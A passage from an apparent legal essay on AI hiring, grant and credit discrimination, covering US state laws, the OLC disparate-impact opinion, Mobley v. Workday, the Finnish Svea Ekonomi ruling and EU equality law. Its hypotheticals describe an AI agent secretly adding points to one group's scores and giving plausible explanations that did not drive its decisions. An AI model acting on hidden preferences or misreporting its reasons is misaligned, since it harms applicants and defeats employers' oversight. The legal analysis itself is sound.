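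These rights would do little for someone who lost because of a hidden preference. Suppose a Colorado city uses the grant agent, the grants count as public benefits, and the agent adds five points to group B's scores though no one asked it to. The group A applicant who scored 73 learns that an agent scored the application and can correct a wrong income figure, but not the score itself, because Colorado's right to correct data excludes scores, opinions and predictions. The city's explanation is also unlikely to include the five points if the city doesn't know about them. A paired test could reveal them, but the new law, unlike the old one, has no general duty of care that would push the city to run one.

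California gives businesses a limited incentive to test their systems. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a system only to assess applicants' ability to do a job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would be wise to have evidence that the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado's new law gives users a different reason to be careful. It voids contract terms that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of a system, so an employer can't make its software supplier pay for the employer's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026).

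### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Justice Department's case against Colorado was part of a wider federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, saying that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so enforcement had depended on the agencies.

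Title VII is harder to change by regulation because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, therefore asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether those provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. On 9 June, the office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

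Like the argument against Colorado, the opinion rests on the premise that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer liable for disparities has a constant reason to look at race and adjust its decisions. The government may not discriminate by race, and under the opinion's reasoning it may not pressure employers to do so on its behalf either. The opinion's main example is *Ricci*.

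*Ricci* supports only part of this. It shows that the pressure exists, but also that Title VII already prohibits employers from giving in to it without strong evidence. According to a footnote in the opinion, though, the threat of liability can distort decisions even when an employer would have won the case. That is a fair point, but it also applies to many other laws that make companies overcautious.

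The opinion keeps disparate impact but reads the statute narrowly, so a disparity leads to liability only when it points to probable intentional discrimination. The table compares Title VII's wording with the three corrections the opinion makes to the EEOC's approach.

| Stage of the case | Title VII | The opinion's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The challenger shows that a particular practice causes the disparity | The challenger must allege specific facts about the cause from the outset, then prove them |
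| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | A rational, convenient or helpful practice is enough, and tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job related |
| Alternative | The employer refuses to adopt a suitable alternative | The challenger must prove that the alternative works equally well, including on cost, and loses if that is reasonably debatable |

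The change to the justification stage would matter most for an AI agent. Suppose group B applicants challenge the ranking that gave interviews to 30% of group A and 20% of their own group. Under federal guidelines from 1978, the employer would normally need a study showing that the scores relate to job performance. The opinion calls those guidelines unlawful and criticizes their detail, citing 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study. Under its reading, the employer could win by giving a plausible reason why a CV score might help find good workers, a test that an inaccurate agent could easily pass.

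### Borrowing from voting law

The opinion's central argument relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that the Act imposes liability only when the circumstances create a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The opinion applies the same standard to jobs. It also models its third correction on the Court's requirement that challengers to an electoral map offer another map that meets the state's legitimate aims just as well.

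The opinion takes its statement of the problem from *Allen v. Milligan*, an unsigned ruling issued a week earlier in Alabama's long dispute over voting districts. It quotes the Court on the need to resolve a "tension" between certain claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The Court was writing about voting, but the Office of Legal Counsel added words in square brackets that identify the claims as disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

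The substitution matters because Title VII sets out who must prove what, while the opinion describes the relevant terms of the Voting Rights Act as vague, which gave the Court room to interpret them. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court required workers to persuade a judge that a practice was unjustified. Congress responded in 1991 by shifting the burden of persuasion to employers. Presuming that tests are job related returns much of that burden to workers.

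The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact under Title VII. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, though neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Yet the opinion lists high-school diplomas and aptitude tests as examples of requirements that are presumptively job related. The opinion's answer is that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect, so discriminatory intent was a serious possibility. Those facts look suspicious, but the Court said explicitly that the absence of bad intent would not make the requirements lawful.

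The opinion's claim that the constitutional question is open is better supported. The Court expressly left that question undecided in *Ricci*. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The justices who decided *Callais* might well extend it to employment in a suitable case.

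Until they do, the opinion has limited force. It guides the EEOC and other executive agencies, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't bind judges, who must still follow *Griggs* and the 1991 statute. It also doesn't cover age discrimination, where the constitutional objection is weaker because courts don't apply strict scrutiny to age. Some summaries overstate its position on *Weber* and *Johnson*, the precedents for voluntary affirmative action. It says only that "some might argue" that later cases have fatally undercut them. An employer that relied on the opinion and stopped checking its agent would face less risk from the EEOC, but workers and applicants could still sue.

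### One correction to the grant model

The complaint against Colorado and the opinion both treat adjusting a system to change its racial results as discrimination. Developers who remove bias often use racial data too, which makes the two activities hard to tell apart. One correction to the grant agent can serve as a test case.

Suppose groups A and B are racial groups, and the agent's scoring model counts money owed to banks as a sign of need but ignores money owed to relatives. The developer compares old scores with careful home visits and finds that the model underestimates group B's need on average, because people in group B borrow from relatives more often. The developer changes the model to count both kinds of debt for everyone. The finished model never receives anyone's race. The table shows the new scores of the eight applicants near the cutoff, assuming that nobody else crosses it.

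| Group | Old score | Grant? | Owes relatives money? | New score | Grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | yes | no | 75 | yes |
| B | 74 | yes | no | 74 | yes |
| A | 73 | yes | no | 73 | no |
| A | 72 | yes | yes | 76 | yes |
| B | 71 | no | yes | 77 | yes |
| A | 70 | no | no | 70 | no |
| B | 69 | no | no | 69 | no |
| B | 66 | no | yes | 71 | no |

The correction moves one grant from group A to group B, making the totals 59 and 41, whereas the five-point bonus moved two. It doesn't raise the score of the group B applicant on 69, who has no family debts, but it does raise the score of the group A applicant on 72, who has some. Group B's success rate is still about 0.69 of group A's, well short of four fifths, so someone aiming for racial balance would have to make further changes.

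### Is race-aware design disparate treatment?

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat many technical methods for making models fairer as affirmative action. In the admissions cases, courts required individual consideration and rejected numerical weights for race, but fairness methods are inherently numerical. Ho and Xiang looked for a safer legal basis in government contracting cases, which allow race-based remedies when an institution has evidence of its own past discrimination. Under this approach, the size of the correction would have to match the institution's responsibility for the present disparity.

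*SFFA* made that warning more pressing three years later. The warning applies most clearly to a developer who gives each racial group its own cut-off, or who trains a model until the groups receive equal shares. If it also applied to the debt correction, the city would need evidence that it had discriminated against group B in the past. It probably has none, because *Vitolo* required evidence of intentional discrimination, and whoever designed the form asked about bank loans and overlooked family loans. The city would then have to keep a score that it knew was less accurate for applicants in both groups, because it had found the error by looking at race. This odd result suggests that affirmative action is the wrong category for the correction.

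Pauline Kim, a law professor, reaches that conclusion by another route in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Kim argues that scholars who look for a justification should first ask whether a given use of race discriminates against anyone. Building a model involves many choices about what to predict, which data to collect and which features to include, so there is no neutral version to which the previously favoured group is entitled. Much debiasing therefore needs no special justification, and only strategies that discriminate have to meet the demanding tests for affirmative action.

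The debt correction fits this argument well. The group A applicant with a score of 73 loses a grant to someone in greater need, based on a question that everyone answered. The result would have been the same if that applicant had belonged to group B. *Inclusive Communities* offers some support in a passage that the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't quote, where the Court wrote that being aware of race while using race-neutral tools does not by itself invalidate an effort to solve a problem.

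Kim's argument is weaker on how the developer chose which errors to fix. Suppose the model also leaves out the cost of caring for a disabled parent, and this error hurts group A more. A developer who searches only for errors that hurt group B will find the family loans and miss the care costs. Each correction will make the score more accurate, but the one-sided search will shift the model in group B's favour. An applicant in group A could reasonably call that discrimination. Kim is right that nobody has a right to the old model, but people of every race are entitled to the same care when developers correct it.

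In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman makes a different distinction, between using race to decide how to treat someone and using it to choose which other features a model should consider. She argues that the law allows more of the second use than people usually assume. The debt correction is an easy case, because the developer used race only to find out which question was missing.

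The case is harder if a feature predicts need in only one group. Hellman's reasoning could allow a model with two tracks, which uses the feature only for that group. Suppose family debts indicate need among group B applicants but are little evidence of it in group A, so the model counts them only for group B. The group B applicant on 71 still rises to 77 and wins. In group A, the applicant on 72 now gets no credit for family debts and loses, while the applicant on 73 keeps the grant. A paired test that changed only the group listed for the applicant on 72 would give a score of 72 for group A and 76 for group B.

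The two-track model might be more accurate on average, but it uses each applicant's race when it scores them, which changes who is paid. A developer would struggle to persuade an American court that race was used only to select a feature. The kidney formula worked in a similar way, and a jury may decide whether Vanderbilt's use of it was intentional discrimination. Hellman's distinction is therefore most useful to a developer who stops using race before the model is finished.

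Even a neutral correction could be unlawful because of its purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel says that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if someone adopts it for the "purpose of altering racial balance". The Supreme Court may say more about neutral measures when it decides the Montgomery County schools case. The debt correction should be lawful even under a strict version of the purpose rule, unless the project notes show that the aim was 50 grants for each group.

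The opinion's third correction also gives developers a reason to keep looking for models with smaller disparities. Under that correction, an employer who refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity may be hiding a discriminatory motive. Two models can often predict equally well but select different people, so a rejected applicant's expert could produce such an alternative in a lawsuit. An employer that had already compared the alternatives could better explain its choice.

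To prepare for either side of this dispute, a developer can look for errors that hurt any group and record how much each change improves the prediction of need before anyone counts how many grants the change would redirect.

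## Mobley v. Workday and liability for automated screening

Many employers buy their screening software, so the company that could find and fix an error is often not the one rejecting applicants. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on whether the supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley filed it in February 2023 against Workday, a California company whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. The trial court has ruled that discrimination law can apply to a supplier like Workday, but it has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

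### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV says he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Another job was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He also alleges that Workday trained its tools on biased data.

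The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. That July, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the new version to proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Lin compared Mobley's record to a single employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him.

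That comparison is generous, because one person's hundred applications share one CV, and any weakness in it affects all of them. Long runs of rejections are also less rare than they seem. Columbus' BIN 1230, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), reports that the plaintiffs have since cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If everyone had sent exactly 100 applications that year, and every application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700, or roughly 1,300 people, would have been rejected every time without any discrimination. Mobley's record was enough to start a lawsuit, but proving disparate impact requires data on whole groups.

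### A software company as the employer's agent

Federal laws against job discrimination by race, sex, age and disability define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A legal agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, which here means Workday the company, not its software. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that these laws did not cover it. Judge Lin held that a supplier becomes a legal agent when employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates, whether it uses people or software to do it.

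Most software companies would fall outside the rule. Lin wrote that a spreadsheet's maker plays no part in choosing whom to hire when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40. Workday's tools allegedly play a part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it seeks out candidates.

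Her best argument came from a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer. In it, a vendor builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes an April 2024 brief in which the EEOC had also argued that Workday could be liable. The commission has since retreated from disparate impact, the theory the case now depends on.

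It depends on that theory because Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the software could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from his college and graduation year, but he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. He argued that the company knew about their effects. Lin replied that under Ninth Circuit precedent, awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to show intent. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent.

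### Age claims and California law

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Under the federal age discrimination statute, they become part of the suit only if they choose to join. To allow the notice, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required little more than a plausible claim that one policy had affected them all. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

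The age claims are legally vulnerable because courts disagree about whether job applicants, as well as employees, can sue over disparate impact under the age statute. Lin confirmed in March 2026 that applicants can, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, but the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the opposite. Workday asked to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

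The decision of 22 June 2026 concerned California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act did not apply when it screened people outside California for jobs outside the state. Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive notes that the company did not contest this. Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, trace this rejection to *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination.

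The June ruling also let a woman with asthma who has survived cancer pursue a claim that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because that plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

The current dispute is about whether the plaintiffs can sue as groups. In September they asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that customers enable and configure the disputed features, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. The applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature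 and from nearly 500 that had not.

If the software were causing the rejections, older applicants should do worse at employers that had it switched on than at those that did not. "Rejection or silence" is too crude a measure to test this, since most applications end that way. Comparing success rates by age at the two sets of employers would be a better test, but according to Workday, the plaintiffs' data contains no ages and their expert gave no opinion on causation. This missing evidence could hurt the plaintiffs more than any of the legal arguments. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

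### Proving "because of" when nobody chose the weight

Lin's hypothetical vendor knew about the hidden screen, but a language model might apply one without anyone knowing. Suppose an employer tells its agent to rank the 400 applicants for 100 interviews by job skills alone, but the agent adds five points to every group B score. The group A applicant who scored 73 then loses an interview.

This applicant can't rely on disparate impact because the ranking does not fall more heavily on group A. Even with the five points, 29% of group A get interviews, compared with 21% of group B. The applicant has to prove disparate treatment, meaning that the employer acted "because of" race or sex.

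The employer's instructions are the easiest evidence to use. A prompt that tells the agent to favour one group is an explicitly discriminatory policy, and the Supreme Court held in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a good motive doesn't make such a policy neutral. An instruction to find people who resemble the current staff is harder to judge. It is disparate treatment if someone chose the wording to keep a group out. Otherwise it is a neutral practice, which applicants can challenge only for its disparate impact.

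Without such an instruction, the applicant might show that the employer knew about the agent's preference and did nothing. *Mobley* makes this difficult if the employer knew only that one group got fewer interviews. If a paired test has revealed the preference and the employer keeps using the agent, it has come close to adopting a five-point bonus as its own policy. No court appears to have decided this. Proof may also be hard to get, because the *Mobley* court ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360.

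An agent's explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence than it looks. If the agent writes that it ranked someone higher because the team needs more women, an applicant could use that as evidence, much like a manager's email saying the same thing. But an explanation that mentions only experience proves little, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the score. When an employer gives a false reason for a decision, a jury may infer that it was hiding discrimination. That inference makes sense for people, who usually know why they are lying. It is weaker when an employer repeats its agent's false explanation, because the employer may sincerely believe it.

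Paired tests give the most direct evidence of causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained but-for causation as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The applicant who scored 73 would have scored 78 and got an interview if they had been in group B.

The test can also flag people who would have lost anyway. In group B, the group A applicant who scored 70 would have received 75, enough to beat the group B applicant whose score was raised from 69 to 74. But 70 would also have been too low if the agent had ignored group membership, which may let the employer avoid damages under Title VII. Federal age claims and Section 1981 claims require but-for causation, a stricter standard than Title VII's motivating factor rule.

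### Is a learned preference disparate treatment?

A paired test shows that the attribute changed the score but not that anyone intended it to, and courts usually treat motive as essential to disparate treatment.

The case for liability starts with the wording of Title VII, whose main prohibition applies to decisions made "because of" race or sex and does not mention intent. Some courts have not required intent when the decision-maker was a person. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), the First Circuit held that biased performance reviews can be disparate treatment even if the manager relied on stereotypes without realising it. If an employer is liable for a recruiter's unconscious preference, it is odd to excuse the same preference in the software that replaced the recruiter. Lin's reasoning about legal agents also supports liability, because she looked at the task the employer had delegated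 and not at how the agent performed it. For the applicant on 73, disparate treatment is the only claim available.

On the other side, the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to subjective decisions in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) because it worried that subconscious stereotypes could persist even if nobody intended to discriminate. That suggests bias without intent belongs under disparate impact, where an employer can defend a practice as job related. A large enough paired test will also find some tiny effect of race or sex in almost any model, so a strict rule against any such effect could make almost every employer that uses a model liable.

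The last objection is the easiest to answer because an effect too small to move anyone across the cut-off doesn't deprive anyone of an interview. *Watson* is a more serious objection. A court could rely on it to require a human motive, even though the case did not involve proof that race had changed a particular score. The fairest rule would let a court order an employer to stop using an agent once a paired test shows the preference, but award damages only for decisions made after the employer knew of the preference or had good reason to check for it. Current law doesn't make this distinction, and an applicant who sued today over a preference that nobody had noticed would probably lose.

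### Four states, four answers

State laws partly settle liability for automated screening by changing what an applicant must prove. California's employment regulations are separate from the state's privacy rules that take effect in 2027. New York's amendment covers all employment practices, whether or not they involve AI.

| State | In force since | Who must comply | What the rule prohibits | Role of testing |
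|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | Employers and their legal agents | Using an automated system that discriminates, through treatment or impact | Courts may consider testing, or the lack of it |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers | Using AI that has the effect of discriminating, or postcodes as a proxy for a protected group | Not mentioned |
| New York | December 2025 | Employers | Practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, whatever the intent | Not mentioned |
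| Texas | January 2026 | AI developers and deployers | Developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Can support a defence for a company that finds its own violation |

California's rule on testing is the most detailed. Courts may consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what the results were and what the company did about them. Testing is not a complete defence, and if an employer ignored a test that showed a five-point preference, the test would count against the employer. A supplier that wants credit for testing will usually have to disclose the results, and so give up the privilege that Workday relied on.

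Illinois law may help the applicant who scored 73 the most. It prohibits AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". This could mean only disparate impact, in which case group A's higher success rate would defeat the claim. But it could also cover software that treats individuals differently because of race or sex, even if nobody intended it. New York's amendment is less open to the second reading because it concerns a practice's effect on a group.

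Under the Texas law, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. An employer that never tests its agent gives the state little evidence of intent, so the law does less than California's to encourage testing. Applicants in Texas can still bring federal claims under Title VII.

### When the employer writes the instructions

Three companies may be involved in producing one ranking of job applicants. A developer trains a general language model, a builder turns it into an agent for screening applicants, and an employer tells the agent what to look for. The employer can't escape Title VII by delegating its hiring, so it remains responsible whatever the other two did. It is an open question when the developer or the builder is also liable.

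If the employer prompts the agent to reject everyone over 40, the builder is in much the same position as the maker of Lin's spreadsheet, because the software only applies the employer's criterion. A builder that knew about the instruction and helped refine it could still face a claim for aiding discrimination. Mobley's claim of that kind under California law failed in 2024 because he had not identified a customer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of the discrimination.

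If the prompt asks only for the best-qualified applicants and the agent adds five points to group B's scores, the employer didn't write the preference. The builder sold a product that ranks people for interviews, the kind of task that made Workday a potential legal agent. In California, the builder would be directly liable for its own part under *Raines*. The preference may have begun with the developer, which trained the model, but no employer delegated hiring to it. Under Lin's test, the developer would probably escape liability unless it also offered the model as a screening tool. It would then have the least legal reason to correct the model, even though it is best able to do so. Builders can still press it to act through their contracts.

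Most real prompts fall in between. An employer might ask for "people like our top performers" and attach ten CVs, eight of them from group A. If the agent then favours group A, the cause could be the examples, its training, or both. To find out, the builder can run one paired test with the employer's instructions and another with a plain request to rank by skills. If the preference appears only with the employer's instructions, the employer caused it. If it appears in both tests, the builder would have found it by testing its own product.

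Custom instructions also make it harder for applicants to sue together. Lin let applicants alleging age discrimination proceed as a group because Workday's system was allegedly one policy that affected them all. Workday now replies that each customer configured the system differently. That argument would be stronger if every employer had written its own prompt. Applicants would then need to show that the same preference persists across many employers' prompts, which they can't do unless those employers have kept the prompts. California requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. A careful employer anywhere would save each version of its prompt, along with the model version and the resulting ranking.

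## A Finnish credit score that counted sex, language and age

Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because he alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. A European claimant doesn't have to show that a company intended to discriminate. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose automated score used sex, first language, age and place of residence, even though the lender's motive was to avoid bad loans.

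### Refused credit for building materials

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated part of the country, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give him a reason, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. The company then said it had relied on a statistical rating, and conceded that such ratings can differ a lot from a person's real circumstances.

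The man had no payment defaults in the lender's own records or in the credit register. The lender had not asked about his income and relied on a score based on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. The scoring system awarded points according to the share of each group with a bad credit record, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

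Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women have bad credit records, and a lender accepts only groups with a rate below 8%. It will refuse every man, including the 90% with clean records. Svea Ekonomi had already checked this applicant's record and found nothing wrong. The score added only information about how common bad records were among people who resembled him.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reach a settlement and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018, in decision 216/2017, the tribunal prohibited the practice under both the Equality Act and the Non-Discrimination Act, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct multiple discrimination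 and that the lender had six months to change it or pay €100,000. The lender announced an appeal but never filed one. The Data Protection Ombudsman separately ordered the lender to explain the logic of its score.

### The statistical defence

The lender relied on a provision of Finnish law that allows different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable aim and is proportionate. Lenders have to assess creditworthiness, and detailed checks are hard to fit into a small online purchase. The tribunal accepted the lender's aim but not its method. According to passages quoted in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024), it held that assessing creditworthiness means looking at the applicant's own credit history, income and assets. The lender had based its decision solely on how other people behaved.

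The tribunal then considered each attribute. EU law already barred the use of sex. Scoring by first language in practice sorted people by ethnicity, and it most disadvantaged minorities who spoke neither Finnish nor Swedish. On residence, the lender had offered no evidence that an area's average showed whether an individual resident could repay. Age might be relevant when a lender assesses young people, but not in the way this score used it.

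The line between a person's own behaviour and other people's is less clear than the tribunal implied. Even a model that uses an applicant's income learns from past borrowers how much weight to give it. A better reason to treat income differently from sex, language or age is that it bears directly on this applicant's ability to repay, and the lender can check it. The decision also leaves room for statistics, because the tribunal objected to a refusal based on statistics alone.

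Svea Ekonomi's country manager complained that no outside body should define a lender's criteria, and that the decision affected the whole industry. The ombudsman agreed that it had wider effects, telling Equinet that other creditors seemed to use similar scores. The Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, found in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) that every lender it examined now used income data, but that some had still never checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

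### A short list of exceptions

In EU law, a legitimate aim can justify indirect discrimination but generally not direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre considered Elisabeth Dekker the best candidate for a job but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The EU Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, that the cost did not justify it, and that Dekker did not have to prove the employer was at fault.

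The exceptions differ by attribute, and so do the fields the EU's equality directives cover. The table leaves out positive action, which has its own limits, and a newer, separate rule on consumer credit.

| Attribute | At work | In credit, housing and other services | Main exceptions for direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | yes | yes | Genuine job requirements |
| Sex | yes | yes, except education, media and advertising | Genuine job requirements; proportionate single-sex services, such as a women's shelter |
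| Religion or belief | yes | no | Genuine job requirements; some posts in religious organisations |
| Disability | yes | no | Genuine job requirements |
| Sexual orientation | yes | no | Genuine job requirements |
| Age | yes | no | Genuine job requirements; proportionate measures with a legitimate social or employment aim |

Courts apply even the broader exceptions strictly. The Court of Justice accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for German firefighters in *Wolf* (2010), but rejected the same limit for a Spanish city's police in *Vital Pérez* (2014) because the police work was less physically demanding. An employer whose agent favours younger applicants would need evidence about the particular job to justify this.

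Outside employment, EU anti-discrimination directives leave large gaps. At the time of the Finnish decision, the directives alone would have prohibited outright only one of Svea Ekonomi's four variables, sex. They didn't cover age in lending, and they covered language and residence only if using them disadvantaged an ethnic group. The tribunal could go further because Finland's statute has an open-ended list of protected attributes, as HelpAge International explains.

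The EU has since banned discrimination on more grounds in consumer credit. Its second Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 2026, prohibits lenders from discriminating on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, religion, disability and language. But lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, so the rule is less strict than the ban on direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin. In 2008, the European Commission proposed a directive to extend protection by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to goods and services in general. The member states must agree to it unanimously, and they failed to do so in more than 15 years of negotiation.

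So if A and B were religious groups, an agent that added five points to group B's scores when choosing tenants for private flats would not breach any EU equality directive, though it could breach national law. Adding the same bonus when scoring applicants for apprenticeships would be direct discrimination.

### Nationality and ethnic origin

Because the race directive does not cover nationality, foreigners have uneven protection. EU citizens can rely on free-movement law, and long-term residents from outside the EU have some separate rights to equal treatment. The new consumer credit rule also protects anyone legally resident in the EU from different treatment based on nationality, again unless objective criteria justify it. Otherwise, foreigners depend mainly on national law. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act includes nationality among its listed attributes, according to MTV Uutiset, a Finnish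 news site.

Country of birth isn't the same as ethnic origin either. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen, for extra proof of identity before a car loan because his driving licence showed he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, partly because the lender's rule applied to everyone born outside the EU and its close trading partners and did not single out any ethnic group.

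In December 2025 the Court took a less restrictive line in a case about Danish public housing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) confirms that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. The Court listed the factors that together make up ethnic origin: nationality, religion, language, cultural and traditional origin, and background. But a rule that covers several ethnic groups can still be direct discrimination, and a rule can be indirect discrimination even if more than one group suffers.

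That list matters for language models because an agent rarely relies on citizenship alone. If it lowers the score of an applicant who has a Somali name and mentions Arabic lessons and a childhood in Mogadishu, it has combined several of the Court's factors. The race directive would then cover the agent, even though it might not cover a crude rule about citizenship.

### An accurate average is not a defence

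Svea Ekonomi could not use sex because of *Test-Achats*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2011. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states keep differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this option for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the Court struck down the option with effect from 21 December 2012.

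The insurers were right that women live longer on average. They lost because the Court reasoned that the directive itself treated men and women as comparable for insurance pricing, so an exemption with no end date contradicted its aim. This narrow ground doesn't really answer the insurers' argument that people with different life expectancies are not comparable when they buy life insurance. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, gave a better answer, which was that life expectancy also depends on things such as work, diet and smoking, and that insurers used sex because it was easy to record.

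Suppose the city's agent allocates 100 loans by need, and a careful study finds that women understate their need by five points on average. Adding five points to every woman's score would make the average for women correct. It would also be direct sex discrimination, and the quality of the study would be no defence. (If the money were a gift, the city might argue that the directive on services doesn't apply, since a service in EU law is normally something people pay for. National law would probably still stop it.)

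Some uses of group averages remain legal after the ruling. Insurers may still price by age under EU law, because the equality directives don't cover age in services. Consumer lenders may do so only if objective criteria justify it. Insurers may also use some variables that correlate with sex. The Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats* allow motor insurers to charge more for powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size itself affects risk. The guidelines would not let them charge by the driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve as proxies for sex.

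Removing an attribute also does not help everyone in the group that the law set out to protect. In many countries, young women had paid less than young men for car insurance, and they lost that advantage when insurers could no longer use sex to set prices. Similarly, a woman whom Svea Ekonomi had accepted only because of the extra points it gave women might have failed under a score that ignored sex.

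### When a proxy is direct discrimination

How a court classifies a proxy matters especially in lending, where there are almost no exceptions for direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin.

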